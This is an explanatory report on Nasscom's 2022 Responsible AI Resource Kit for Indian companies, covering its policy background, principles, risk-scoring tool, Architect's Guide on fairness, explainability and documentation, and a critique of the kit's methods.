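# Nasscom's Responsible AI Resource Kit for Indian Developers (2022)

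## What the kit was, who made it and whom it was for

Nasscom's Responsible AI Resource Kit is a free set of guidance documents and self-assessment tools for companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). Responsible AI means building and using AI in line with stated principles such as fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability. Nasscom, the National Association of Software and Service Companies, is the trade association of India's technology industry. It published the kit in October 2022 in partnership with Microsoft, IBM Research, Deloitte, Tata Consultancy Services and Fractal Analytics.

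The kit helps managers judge how risky an AI system is and gives engineers advice for each stage of building one. It also includes a questionnaire that companies can use to rate their own practices. Using the kit is voluntary.

In reporting on the launch, *Can Economics, Psychology students become AI scientist?* (Kaushal, 2022) recalled two cases that show the kind of harm at issue. In the first, Amazon dropped a recruiting tool that discriminated against women. The tool drew on data from a period when men dominated the technology industry. In the second, taken from an Accenture report, a credit card company's AI cut a customer's limit from €9,700 to €3,400 because he had shopped in places whose customers were expected to repay badly, although he owned his home and ran a successful public relations firm. Companies can cause such harm without intending to, which is the basic argument for checking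 a system before release.

### Nasscom and the rules of 2022

Nasscom dates from 1988 and had more than 3,000 member companies in 2022, from start-ups to multinationals with a presence in India, according to *Feedback to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) Consultation Paper* (2022). Nasscom wrote this submission with the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body it had set up. The submission went to the telecom regulator on 4 November, less than four weeks after the kit's launch, and it explains much about why a trade association would write a toolkit on AI ethics.

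India had no AI law and no data protection act in force at that point, but general statutes such as the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the Consumer Protection Act of 2019 applied to AI products. Nasscom and DSCI asked for a personal data protection law first. After that, they argued, the government should work out which uses of AI carry high risk, check whether existing laws cover them, and write new rules only for the gaps. They thought it was too early to set up an AI regulator.

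They also pointed out that lawmaking was not the only option, and cited Nasscom's *Responsible AI Architect's Guide*, the part of the kit for technical staff, as an example. So within a month of the launch, Nasscom was using the kit as evidence in a policy argument. This is no reason to dismiss its contents, but Nasscom had written the voluntary guidance and was also telling a regulator that voluntary measures could achieve some of what regulation would. It had an interest in that being true.

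NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published a national AI strategy in 2018 and followed it with two papers on responsible AI. The first, *Approach Document for India Part 1*, came out in February 2021 and set out seven principles derived from the Indian Constitution and the laws made under it.

The second, *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021), was published that August and dealt with putting the principles into practice. Satish and Syal proposed that regulation should increase with the likelihood of harm. The government could let companies regulate themselves where the risk looked low and make responsible AI practices compulsory where it was high. It could also make them compulsory for any AI system it bought. Companies could set up internal ethics boards, use self-assessment guides and bring in external auditors. Satish and Syal also suggested that industry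 bodies and the government help create and share open materials and tools.

Nasscom's kit fits that last suggestion closely, because it is open, it comes from an industry body, and much of it is self-assessment. The compulsory half of the proposal had to come from the government, since a trade association has no power to bind anyone. Companies therefore got the same voluntary kit whether their products were high-risk or harmless.

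### The launch and the people behind the kit

Nasscom launched the kit on Tuesday 11 October 2022. The date comes from Kaushal's report, dated Wednesday 12 October, which places the launch "on Tuesday". Kaushal left Microsoft out of the list of partners, but Gupta named all five in *Industry body Nasscom launches responsible AI hub and resource kit*. Nasscom reported that over 90 people attended the three-hour event in person and over 440 online.

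At the same event, Nasscom opened the Responsible AI Hub, its wider programme for responsible AI. On its *Responsible AI Hub* web page, Nasscom says it aims to get responsible AI adopted "at scale" and to strengthen the industry's capacity and commitment to build and use AI safely. The Hub's work includes policy and training, in India and abroad.

Abhishek Singh, then head of the National e-Governance Division under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, launched both. The kit therefore had a senior official's public support, though no legal force. According to OpenGov Asia, Singh told the audience that the biggest challenge in India was making sure that business interests match the principles of responsible AI. This is the central difficulty for a voluntary kit, because a company has little reason to follow the guidance if a fairer model costs more and earns nothing extra.

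Kaushal quoted Debjani Ghosh, then Nasscom's president, as saying that "trust is the currency of business". On this view, customers reward companies they trust, so acting responsibly is profitable. A survey by the consulting firm Capgemini, which NITI Aayog had cited, gave this some support. AI systems that people saw as ethical had a 44-point advantage in Net Promoter Score, a measure of how readily customers would recommend a company, and 41% of senior executives reported having abandoned an AI system over ethical concerns. But the first figure is limited evidence because it concerns systems that people *see* as ethical, and customers can rarely inspect a credit model or a hiring tool. A company could therefore win their trust through publicity without improving the model.

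Singh's other theme was who gets to build AI. He wondered aloud whether a student strong in physics, economics, psychology or neuroscience might make a better AI scientist, and he called for work across disciplines. The kit's own contributors came from a narrower circle. Nasscom names 30 of them at the end of the Architect's Guide:

| Employer | Contributors named |
|---|---|
| Nasscom | 7 |
| Microsoft | 7 |
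| Deloitte | 6 |
| IBM Research | 5 |
| Fractal Analytics | 3 |
| Tata Consultancy Services | 2 |

Most of the listed contributors are researchers, engineers, data specialists or consultants. None is listed as a member of a university, a government department or a civil society group, and none of the partner companies is a start-up. Satish and Syal had advised companies to work with legal experts, social-sector experts and representatives of people a system might affect. Nasscom may have consulted such people informally, but the list does not show it. At least one contributor, Microsoft India's national technology officer Rohini Srivathsa, had a personal link to the earlier government work, as NITI Aayog had thanked her in both of its papers.

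### The principles and the parts

The kit is based on a list of principles, which OpenGov Asia reported in full. Most of them repeat NITI Aayog's principles, in places word for word.

| NITI Aayog, 2021 | Nasscom's kit, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Reliability and safety |
| Equality | (no separate principle) |
| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | Inclusivity and non-discrimination |
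| Privacy and security | Privacy; security |
| Transparency | Transparency; explainability |
| Accountability | Accountability |
| Protection and reinforcement of positive human values | Protection and reinforcement of positive human values |
| (no separate principle) | Compliance |

NITI Aayog's second paper defines transparency as recording how a system works and opening it to outside scrutiny as far as possible. Explainability is narrower and means that a person affected by a decision, such as the refusal of a loan, can find out why the system made it. NITI Aayog had discussed explainability at length but had not made it a separate principle. Compliance means following the law and other binding rules.

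The absence of NITI Aayog's principle of equality is harder to explain. That principle requires a system to treat people alike when their relevant circumstances are alike. It largely overlaps with non-discrimination, which forbids denying a qualified person an opportunity because of their identity, such as their religion, caste or sex. But a model that accepts only one of two loan applicants with the same religion, caste, sex and finances breaks the equality principle, though it may not be discriminating. Perhaps Nasscom thought the two principles overlapped enough to merge them.

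The kit turns these principles into practice through three parts:

- The Governance Framework offers management structures and tools for finding and reducing ethical risk, including Nasscom's *Risk Identification and Assessment Tool*, which scores each risk by its likelihood and impact.
- The maturity assessment is a questionnaire with which a company rates how far its responsible AI practices have developed.
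- The Architect's Guide takes technical staff through the AI lifecycle, the stages of a project from first idea to monitoring after release.

Two of these documents, the risk tool and the Architect's Guide, are still publicly available in full. Both are on INDIAai, a national AI portal that Nasscom set up in a joint venture with the central government. They are Nasscom's own guidance, though the portal's government address may lead visitors to take them for official policy. On the portal's page for the Governance Framework, Nasscom presents only the risk tool, not the management structures that OpenGov Asia mentioned. Readers have to rely on descriptions of those structures and of the maturity assessment.

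### One kit for every industry

Nasscom called its tools "sector-agnostic", meaning that a bank, a hospital and a software firm can all use the same documents. Akbar Mohammed of Fractal Analytics, a leading contributor, told INDIAai that the team had produced a framework "that anybody can leverage". According to the interview, the team's major challenge was making the framework adaptable to every industry.

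In their November submission, Nasscom and DSCI argued that a list of risks general enough to cover every AI system has limited value and, past a certain point, becomes an exercise in abstraction. AI systems usually serve one specific purpose, and a credit-scoring model carries different risks from a system that designs a phone network. They proposed standardising the method of assessing risk while letting the risks vary. The kit broadly follows this approach. Nasscom supplies a general library of risks and tells each company to choose those that apply to its own case. How well this works depends on the person choosing, since a hospital that overlooks a danger specific to medicine will get little help from a list written for all industries.

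The other term in Nasscom's description is "self-regulation", meaning rules that firms adopt voluntarily and can ignore without legal penalty. According to the launch material, the kit lets enterprises "independently assess" their AI systems for ethical compliance. This means that companies assess their own systems, not that an independent assessor does it.

### The intended readers

The documents are meant for different people inside a company. Nasscom wrote the risk tool for "AI-led enterprises" and expects their management to use the results to decide whether to continue, discontinue or closely monitor a system. The Architect's Guide is for systems designers, software architects, developers and data scientists. Mohammed's colleague Sagar Shah told INDIAai that this second group needed something of its own because an organisation's leaders may want it to be more responsible while its analysts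 and developers, busy with their daily jobs, give the idea little thought. The team therefore tried to think like practitioners and translate the principles into behaviours. One of these was "human centricity", which for Shah meant thinking about people first.

Nasscom lists start-ups among the Hub's audiences, and a free kit would clearly appeal to them. Satish and Syal had noted the worry that compliance raises costs and keeps new companies out of a market. They wrote that some start-ups manage by making one member of the leadership team responsible for responsible AI, while staff learn from open courses and use open tools. But parts of the kit require a much larger organisation. In the Architect's Guide, Nasscom wants senior leadership, legal teams, social scientists and data scientists to develop internal dashboards for AI risk together. A company of ten people has no legal team and probably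 no social scientist, so it would have to choose the parts it could manage.

Government departments could also use the kit. According to OpenGov Asia, the government stood to benefit from it in its own programmes, and the Hub's audiences include central and state departments, research institutions and international development agencies. The documents themselves, however, address enterprises. Several of the risk tool's measures of damage are framed in terms of revenue and growth, so a welfare department would need to replace them with measures of harm to the people it serves.

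### What the contributors promised

The two Fractal contributors hoped to bring the kit's principles and practices into thousands of Indian companies in the coming months, and warned that failing to adopt responsible AI, or adopting it wrongly, might one day wipe companies out. Shah also wrongly told INDIAai that India was "the first nation to think about practicing responsible AI". Nasscom and DSCI cited a count of at least 84 documents with AI principles or guidelines worldwide by 2019, and Satish and Syal had described frameworks from Germany, Australia and elsewhere.

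Shah's argument about foreign law was better supported. He expected the United States and other countries to introduce new bills within months, and he wanted Indian developers to know that these would affect them. The European Commission had already proposed an AI regulation in April 2021, with specific requirements for high-risk systems. India exported software services worth $128.6 billion in 2019–20, according to Satish and Syal, so many of Nasscom's members had customers who might soon have to obey such rules. Shah spoke only of making companies aware of the change and did not claim that using the kit would satisfy any foreign law.

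The contributors promised that training courses would soon follow as part of the kit, and that they would keep improving the documents because results in practice might differ from what they had expected. Gupta reported that Nasscom also intended to maintain the kit as an "evolving reference", building on new research and on good practice from industry, government, universities, think tanks and civil society.

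## The risk tool and the company self-assessment

The *Risk Identification and Assessment Tool* fills eight pages, most of them tables. A company picks out the risks that apply to its AI system, scores each one, and plots the scores on a coloured chart called a heat map. Nasscom supplies the list of risks and the scoring formula, but the company uses its own judgement to score them.

### The library of risks

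Nasscom's list, the AI Risk Library, has 43 risks in 11 categories.

| Category | Risks | An example, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 3 | AI strategy out of step with the company's values |
| Financial | 3 | Direct losses from incorrect models |
| Data | 4 | Test data very different from real data |
| Technology | 4 | No fallback when a model fails |
| Algorithmic | 7 | Biased training data |
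| Cyber (privacy and security) | 4 | Use of personal data without consent |
| People | 6 | Staff losing their skills because of AI |
| Regulatory | 3 | No disaster recovery plan |
| External | 2 | Network failure that makes the system unavailable |
| Third party or fourth party (a supplier's own supplier) | 4 | Unclear division of duties with a vendor |
| Societal | 3 | Automation that widens inequality |

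Most of the library concerns how a company runs its AI projects. Sixteen of the 43 entries begin with "lack", such as Risk 21, "Lack of mechanisms to verify if the model continues to work as intended". Engineers call the underlying problem model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as its training data goes out of date.

Fewer entries describe harm to people outside the company. Risk 23 is "Customers unable to opt-in and opt-out from sharing their private information", and risk 42 is "Non-transparent AI models unfairly excluding certain individuals or sections of the society" from services and opportunities. Risk 41 is listed as a societal risk, but it describes companies' indifference to the effects of AI on society "leading to erosion of consumer trust", so the harm seems to be the lost trust rather than the effects on society.

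The entries also overlap. Bias comes up in at least five of them (risks 7, 8, 15, 16 and 31), so a company with one bad dataset could enter the problem once or several times, and the choice affects the scores. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of risk methods for companies that aim to build AI with human-level general abilities, points out that describing risks in more detail produces more entries, each with a lower rating. A single entry for "biased model" might therefore be rated high, while five narrower entries would all be rated medium or low.

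### Scoring a risk

The impact score, I, runs from 1 to 5. The company rates the risk on seven measures and takes the highest rating, so a serious legal problem produces a high score even if the other six ratings are 1. Three of the measures are financial: revenue, gross margin, and contracted annual recurring revenue, which is the yearly income from existing contracts. The other four are growth rate, legal and regulatory compliance, brand reputation, and information security. Nasscom leaves the scales blank, so each company decides how many million dollars of lost revenue make a 3 or a 5.

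The likelihood score, L, also runs from 1 to 5, but here Nasscom fixes the scale:

| L | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Almost certain | 81–99% |
| 4 | Likely | 61–80% |
| 3 | Possible | 41–60% |
| 2 | Unlikely | 21–40% |
| 1 | Rare | 1–20% |

Nasscom gives no time period for these percentages, and the choice of period can change a risk's score. Suppose a failure has a 5% chance of happening in any month, independently of the other months. Over one month, it belongs in the lowest band. Over a year, the chance of at least one failure is about 46%, which scores 3. If the impact is 5, the same risk scores 5 over a month and 15 over a year. A company can avoid this problem by using the same period for every risk.

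The risk score is the product I × L. Nasscom treats a score of 15 or more as high, 10 to 14 as medium and anything below 10 as low. The full grid looks like this:

| | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **I = 5** | 5 low | 10 medium | 15 high | 20 high | 25 high |
| **I = 4** | 4 low | 8 low | 12 medium | 16 high | 20 high |
| **I = 3** | 3 low | 6 low | 9 low | 12 medium | 15 high |
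| **I = 2** | 2 low | 4 low | 6 low | 8 low | 10 medium |
| **I = 1** | 1 low | 2 low | 3 low | 4 low | 5 low |

Six of the 25 cells are high, four are medium and 15 are low.

The company then gives each risk two more scores from 1 to 5. One is velocity, the time between an event and its impact. A risk scores 1 if the impact takes more than a year and 5 if it comes within hours or a few days.

The tool rates vulnerability on two criteria. The first is the state of the company's defences, which scores 1 if someone is responsible for them and the company reviews them regularly, and 5 if nobody is responsible for them or they do not exist. The second is how hard it is to respond, from 1 for a cheap, standard response with ample time to 5 for one that needs several departments, a large budget or very fast action. Nasscom does not explain how to combine the two ratings into one score. A company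 rated 1 for its strong defences and 5 for a difficult response could report the higher number or the average.

The heat map plots each risk by likelihood on the horizontal axis and impact on the vertical axis. Red, yellow and green areas show high, medium and low risk. A black bubble shows the risk's velocity and a blue bubble shows its vulnerability, with larger bubbles for higher scores.

### An invented example: a hospital's appointment model

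Suppose a hospital in a large Indian city trains a model on the records of past patients and uses it to decide which patients see a specialist first. Staff choose three risks from the library and score them. All the numbers here are invented.

| Risk | L | I | Score | Level | Velocity | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42: unfair exclusion of patients | 4 | 3 | 12 | Medium | 2 | 4 |
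| 21: model drift | 4 | 4 | 16 | High | 3 | 3 |
| 34: no disaster recovery plan | 1 | 5 | 5 | Low | 5 | 5 |

The old records include few people from rural districts, so the staff think the model will probably rank them too low. They expect some bad publicity, which they rate 3, and little effect on the other six measures. They rate drift higher because the hospital is opening new clinics and its mix of patients is changing. A failure of the whole system would stop appointments and cost a lot of revenue, but the staff consider it rare. According to the scores, the hospital should deal with drift first, exclusion second and the recovery plan last.

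The score for the recovery plan depends on how the staff read the entry. They took L to be the chance of a disaster. But risk 34 is the absence of a plan, and the hospital already knows it has none. If L is instead the chance that the plan is missing, L is 5 and the score rises from 5 to 25, the maximum. Nasscom defines likelihood as the probability that a risk materialises, but the definition leaves unclear how to rate something that is already missing. The other entries that begin with "lack" have the same problem.

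### Harm to patients and harm to the hospital

All seven impact ratings measure damage to the company. Suppose the appointment model delays cancer diagnoses for fifty rural patients, who never learn why they waited. Other patients fill the appointments, so revenue holds up, and no journalist or regulator notices. The hospital could rate the impact at 1, which gives a score of 4. If a newspaper exposed the same delays and the scandal did the worst possible damage to the hospital's reputation, the impact would be 5 and the score 20, even though the patients suffered no more. I think this is the most serious weakness in the method, because Nasscom offers it as a check on ethical compliance.

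Two of the measures do cover other people's interests indirectly. Information security includes customers' information as well as the company's, and the legal measure includes harm to patients where the law forbids it. But India still lacked an AI law and a data protection act, so the legal measure covered less than it would have in Europe.

A company sets its own impact scales, so it could also fill the gap itself by adding an eighth measure. If the hospital added harm to patients and rated the delayed diagnoses at 5, exclusion would score 20 whether or not anyone found out. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of measures for general-purpose AI, gives an example of such a scale, whose lowest severity level is a mild inconvenience to the user and whose highest includes a fatality or financial damage above $10 million. Nasscom could have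 included a similar scale, and a hurried company is more likely to use the measures provided than to invent new ones.

The Architect's Guide, the kit's other main document, partly answers the criticism. In it, Nasscom tells teams to plan at the outset how they will identify and document the probability, nature and magnitude of a product's effects on users and society. It adds that the findings may lead a company to delay a system or hold back some of its features. A team that follows both documents would therefore look at harm to patients. But Nasscom does not explain how to factor the team's findings into the risk score, which is what management sees on the heat map.

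### Rare disasters

The risk tool never rates a risk with the maximum impact as high if its probability is 40% or less. At 20% or less, it rates the risk as low and gives it the lowest priority. This is hard to defend for a hospital, since few people would accept a one-in-five chance of a catastrophe.

In the instructions at the start of the document, Nasscom gives the thresholds without a caveat. Near the end, it presents the same numbers as an illustration for a company "with a certain risk appetite". Nasscom would defend the thresholds on that basis and say that other companies can choose their own.

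Changing the thresholds does not solve the problem either. To rate a rare catastrophe as high, the hospital would have to lower the threshold to 5, and 17 of the 25 cells would then be high. These would include a nearly certain event with the smallest possible impact, because it also scores 5. A separate rule would work better, such as sending any risk with an impact of 5 to senior management, whatever its likelihood.

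The difficulty comes from multiplying ratings. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, which critiques a similar scoring method in health care, explains that such ratings give only an order. A patient whose improvement rates a 4 has done better than one who rates a 2, but not necessarily twice as well, so multiplying the ratings has no clear meaning.

For example, if a company defines impact 3 as a loss of $1 million to $10 million and impact 5 as a loss of more than $100 million, a 90% chance of losing $5 million scores 15, a high risk, while a 15% chance of losing $200 million scores 5, a low risk. Yet the expected loss is $4.5 million in the first case and $30 million in the second.

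Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists this kind of reversal among 24 problems with such grids. Another is range compression, where very different values get the same score, as probabilities of 1% and 20% do in Nasscom's table. Krisper recommends giving up risk matrices and working with actual quantities.

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* discusses a finding by the risk researcher Cox that a matrix can do worse than random choice when frequent problems tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Many AI systems plausibly fit that pattern, with small errors every day and serious failures only rarely.

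*Risk assessment at AGI companies*, however, strongly recommends risk matrices to AI developers because they are easy to use and let a company compare very different kinds of risk. Where likelihood is too uncertain, it suggests trying vulnerability instead. Nasscom's users already have a vulnerability score, so they could do this immediately. The missing recovery plan would then score 5 × 5 = 25 instead of 5.

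A start-up with no record of past failures would have to guess at the quantities Krisper wants, so it might still do better with the grid than with nothing. Using the grid gets a team to go through the risks and argue about them, which is useful even if the resulting order is unreliable. Nasscom used prompts instead of scores in its later Developer's Playbook.

### From scores to a decision

The risk score does not include velocity or vulnerability. In the hospital example, the missing recovery plan has the top rating on both but still scores as low risk. The heat map partly makes up for this, because it would show the plan in the green area with the largest possible black and blue bubbles. A manager would probably ask about the plan after seeing the map, but not after seeing only a ranked list of scores.

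Nasscom also gives no rule for combining the scores of separate risks into a rating for the whole system. It recommends that a company discard a high-risk AI system "and/or" monitor it closely, but the thresholds apply to single risks. The hospital's model has one high risk, one medium and one low. Perhaps one high risk makes the whole model high-risk, but Nasscom does not say so.

Adding up the scores would not help because, as *Risk assessment at AGI companies* notes, two risks in the lowest category do not necessarily equal one in the category above. This is one reason to leave the verdict to managers who know the system, as Nasscom does. The drawback is that a company can find a high risk, choose to monitor it and release the system anyway while still following the instructions.

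A small change in judgement can also turn the high risk into a medium one. If the hospital's staff put the probability of drift at 60% instead of 61%, L falls from 4 to 3 and the score from 16 to 12. Nasscom does not specify who should do the scoring or when to repeat it, so the team that wants to launch a model may be the one that rates it. It would be sensible for someone outside the team to score the risks separately and compare the results.

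### The rest of the Governance Framework

The launch reports by Gupta and OpenGov Asia also mentioned management structures, but it is unclear what these were, since Nasscom's web page for the framework has only the risk tool. The tool's PDF has "Responsible AI Governance Framework" at the top of every page. CeRAI, a responsible AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, likewise describes the framework as a way to identify and assess risks. The tool may be all that Nasscom published under the framework's title.

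The tool contains a few hints about management. Risk 33 is the absence of an internal body or mechanism to control malicious use of AI, and risk 28 is a lack of clearly defined roles in developing, testing and monitoring models. A company also gets a better vulnerability score if it has made someone responsible for its defences. Nasscom evidently wanted companies to have such arrangements, but the tool does not explain how to set them up, such as who should sit on the internal body or whether it could stop a release.

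### The maturity assessment

Even less is known about the maturity assessment, whose questions and scoring method do not appear to be publicly available. CeRAI lists the kit's other two parts but not the assessment. For Nasscom's *The State of Responsible AI in India 2023* (2023), executives chose one of four maturity levels and answered nine questions based partly on benchmarks from the kit. Nasscom does not say that the levels or the questions came from the kit's questionnaire.

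Nasscom's earlier AI Maturity Assessment Framework, which is easy to confuse with this assessment, measures how ready a company is to use AI. The company answers multiple-choice questions under eight headings: leadership commitment, impact, people and culture, process, innovation, data, technology, and a combined heading for ethics, control and governance. Its combined score places it in one of four stages, from "explorer" through "enthusiast" and "expert" to "evangelist". It also gets a score for each heading and suggestions for its next steps.

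The same four stages appear in EY and Nasscom's *NASSCOM AI Adoption Index*, which drew on a survey of 350 enterprises and about 30 interviews with executives. India scored 2.45 out of 4 in 2022, which put it at the enthusiast stage. The index measured how far companies had adopted AI, and ethics and governance was one of its six dimensions. A company with weak safeguards could still reach a high stage through its investment, data and technology, so the label "evangelist" is poor evidence that a company uses AI responsibly.

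## The Architect's Guide for technical teams

The *Responsible AI Architect's Guide* runs to 44 numbered pages, most of them on how to build, test and release an AI system. It opens with Microsoft's 18 guidelines for designing how people and AI systems interact, and illustrates them with two road accidents. In one, the driver of a semi-autonomous car does not know that it detects only moving objects, and it hits a parked fire engine. In the other, a buzzing reminder from a virtual assistant fatally distracts a driver. Both products could cause harm without malfunctioning because their designers had not thought enough about the people using them.

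### The seven stages

Nasscom does not always name a finished product for each stage, so parts of the last column are inferred from its instructions.

| Stage | What the team does | What it should have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Envisioning and impact assessment | Looks for possible harms and weighs them against the benefits | A product vision that records likely harms and a way for users to seek redress |
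| Data collection and processing | Checks where the data come from, whom they represent and whether their use is lawful | A dataset and a document on its origin, quality and changes |
| Prototyping | Agrees on measures of fairness, privacy and robustness | A prototype, a dashboard of these measures and a plan for phased release |
| Testing | Tests behaviour, fairness and resistance to attack | Results that data scientists and users' representatives have verified |
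| Building for production | Joins model development to the company's normal software process | A pipeline that reruns the checks on each new version |
| Deployment | Works through a ten-item check | A running system with documentation and a channel for complaints |
| Monitoring | Watches for changes in data, performance and rules | A current dashboard and a routine for audits |

At the envisioning stage, Nasscom tells teams to discourage or postpone uses whose harms outweigh their benefits, and gives facial recognition as an example. It cites the dangers of racial and gender bias, invasion of privacy and mass surveillance, and concludes that the industry needed to defer the technology and work with governments on regulating it.

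### Harms and biased data

Nasscom distinguishes three kinds of unfairness, and one system can cause several of them:

- **Allocation harm:** a system gives out opportunities or resources unfairly, as when a loan model is biased against one gender.
- **Quality-of-service harm:** a system works worse for some people, as when a voice assistant makes more errors with a certain accent.
- **Representation harm:** a system spreads demeaning stereotypes, or shows a group too much or too little, as when a photo tagger applies racist labels.

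The data chapter describes seven types of bias, including exclusion bias, which comes from deleting information that turns out to matter. An analyst studying spending in one state might drop the city column and lose the difference between urban and rural customers. Eight pages later, Nasscom warns that a pin code, the Indian postal code, can reveal that someone belongs to an underrepresented community. Location data can therefore make a model more accurate but also more discriminatory. Nasscom does not connect the two warnings, so a team would have to compare versions of the model with and without location data.

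### Four kinds of documentation

Nasscom recommends four documents, two for the data and two for the system:

- A datasheet covers how the company collected, labelled, stored and used the data, and the data's limitations.
- A data readiness report covers quality problems, the repairs and who made them.
- A model card records what a model can and cannot do, its intended use and how the team evaluated it.
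- A factsheet covers the whole AI service, including its safety, its security and the tasks it should not perform.

Suppose a bank tests a loan model only on people with salaries. If the model card records this, a colleague who later wants to use the model for farmers can see that it hasn't been tested on them. Nasscom proposes 13 headings for the dataset's document, from the data's origin to a short summary of its quality. This is a lot of writing for a small company, and Nasscom does not suggest which document to write first.

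### Explaining a loan decision

In Nasscom's main worked example, a bank uses a model to review loan applications, and three people each need a different explanation. The example goes back to IBM researchers, who used it in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) and *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) to demonstrate IBM's free AI Explainability 360 toolkit. Nasscom recommends families of techniques, while the IBM papers name specific ones.

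| Person | What they want to know | Nasscom's recommendation | A technique in IBM's toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Whether the model's overall reasoning makes sense | A global post-hoc explainer, a directly interpretable model or a data explainer | GLRM, which builds a model from readable rules |
| Loan officer | Whether a particular recommendation is justified | A local post-hoc explainer | ProtoDash, which finds similar past applicants |
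| Applicant | How to get a better result | A local post-hoc explainer that gives contrastive or counterfactual explanations | CEM, which identifies changes that would alter the decision |

Explanations can be global, covering the whole model, or local, covering a single decision. Post-hoc techniques explain a finished model, often by training a simpler imitation of it. People can read a directly interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, without needing an imitation. Data explainers describe the training data, for example by picking out typical or unusual cases.

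These techniques can give poor explanations. Arya and colleagues describe a company that wanted to know why its model misclassified customer complaints. Experts judged about 80% of CEM's explanations reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method.

A bank may not need a complicated model. In a competition on real applications for home equity credit, the same IBM team won with two rules of three conditions each. The rules were 72% accurate, and the best model of any kind reached about 74%. IBM was reporting on its own tools in both cases, but a bank could reasonably give up two points of accuracy for a model its staff can read.

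### Testing the model

Nasscom wants teams to test behaviour, fairness and resistance to attack. Behavioural tests use a checklist of inputs and expected outputs to check whether the model performs its task. Adversarial tests check whether it withstands attempts to manipulate its inputs, tamper with its training data, copy it or extract private information from it. Nasscom recommends free software for these tests and suggests that one team attack the system while another defends it.

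For fairness between groups, it suggests disparate impact, which compares how often two groups get a favourable result:

disparate impact ratio = approval rate of the disadvantaged group ÷ approval rate of the advantaged group

The ideal value is 1, according to Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, the paper that introduced IBM's fairness toolkit. Here are invented results for a bank's loan model:

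| | Town applicants | Village applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 800 | 200 |
| Approved | 480 (60%) | 60 (30%) |
| Would repay a loan | 500 | 60 |
| Would repay and got approval | 450 (90% of those who would repay) | 54 (90% of those who would repay) |

The ratio is 30% ÷ 60% = 0.5, so villagers are half as likely to get a loan. But the model approves 90% of the people in each group who would repay, which makes it fair by another common measure, equal opportunity. Bellamy and colleagues note that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. A real bank would struggle to fill in the last two rows, because it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

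Nasscom gives no minimum ratio and does not choose between the measures. It asks data scientists and lawyers to work with social scientists on the choice during prototyping. This is sensible because the choice depends on what the bank owes its applicants.

To test fairness to individuals, the team changes details of an application and checks whether the prediction changes. Nasscom also suggests an easy first step, rerunning the existing accuracy tests on minority applicants alone. A small company could do this in an afternoon, though a small sample may give misleading results. Bellamy and colleagues found much more uncertainty in their fairness results for a German credit dataset of 1,000 records than for larger datasets.

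### Reducing bias before, during and after training

A bank that wants to raise its ratio can change the training data (pre-processing), the way the model learns (in-processing) or the finished model's predictions (post-processing). Nasscom's rule for choosing, which comes from Bellamy and colleagues, is that a team can use pre-processing if it can modify the data and in-processing if it can modify the learning algorithm. If it can do neither, as with a model rented from a supplier, it can only use post-processing.

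Reweighing is a simple form of pre-processing. Suppose the bank trained its model on 1,000 past decisions with the approval rates in the table. Overall, 54% of applicants got loans. At that rate, 108 villagers would have got loans instead of 60. The method gives each approved villager a weight of 108 ÷ 60 = 1.8 and each rejected villager a weight of 92 ÷ 140, or about 0.66. Approved and rejected town applicants get weights of 0.9 and 1.15. Both groups now have a weighted approval rate of 54%, so the model is less likely to learn that living in a village means rejection.

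Nasscom misclassifies reweighing as in-processing in its data chapter. Its rule also doesn't account for how well the methods work. In experiments on three datasets, Bellamy and colleagues found that reweighing improved fairness with little loss of accuracy. A post-processing method that favours disadvantaged people in borderline cases also improved fairness, but with a large loss of accuracy. A company that buys a finished model may therefore have to give up more accuracy for fairness than one that controls its own data.

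### From the laboratory to daily use

Nasscom describes a common workflow in which data scientists build a model on a copy of the company's data and hand developers a finished file. The copy may lack the original's access controls, and the data scientists learn of the model's mistakes late. Nasscom recommends a shared pipeline that can run tools for error analysis and explanation whenever someone submits a new version. Automatic checks suit the busy developers whom Shah described to INDIAai, because nobody has to remember to run them. But Nasscom requires only that the pipeline evaluate each model, so one with bad results can still go through unless the team adds a rule to block it.

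Before release, the team works through ten items:

1. Does the system still meet the original requirements?
2. Does it cope with the expected workload, and has the team checked it for bias?
3. How often will people use the model?
4. Will requests come singly or in batches?
5. Can the system grow with the number of users?
6. Does it respond fast enough?
7. Is there a plan for unforeseen failures?
8. Is there a plan for monitoring, maintenance and upgrades?
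9. Can users give feedback, and can staff escalate problems?
10. Is the process for updates automated and open to audit?

Most of the list is ordinary software engineering. Bias comes up only under items 2 and 9, and no item has a pass mark, so the bank could complete the list with its model's ratio still at 0.5.

Nasscom wants a released system reassessed when it gets a major update, its data change noticeably or the rules change. A new use can also bring different rules. For example, face recognition that sorts a photo album must meet a stricter standard if it starts to control access to an essential service.

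### Three case studies without measured results

The guide ends with one case each from Fractal, IBM and Microsoft, of which Fractal's is the most detailed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Fractal worked with a drone manufacturer on software that spotted people standing too close together and alerted the authorities. BigDATAwire's *AI-Based Drone Floated to Enforce Social Distancing* (2020) named the manufacturer as ideaForge.

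The software blurred the people it detected and encrypted their identities. Only authorised users with the right keys could reverse the blurring, and the system logged who did so, when and why. Fractal explained in *Making a case for responsible AI adoption* (2022) that this allowed "enforcement agencies to operate with enough information to do their job".

This case is hard to reconcile with Nasscom's own caution about facial recognition. Fractal had not answered BigDATAwire's question about whether its platform used that technology. Even if it did not, the system filmed people in public and let officials identify them, so the worries about privacy and mass surveillance still apply. The blurring and the log are real safeguards, but the public authority supervised access to a system it also used, and neither account mentions an outside body checking the log.

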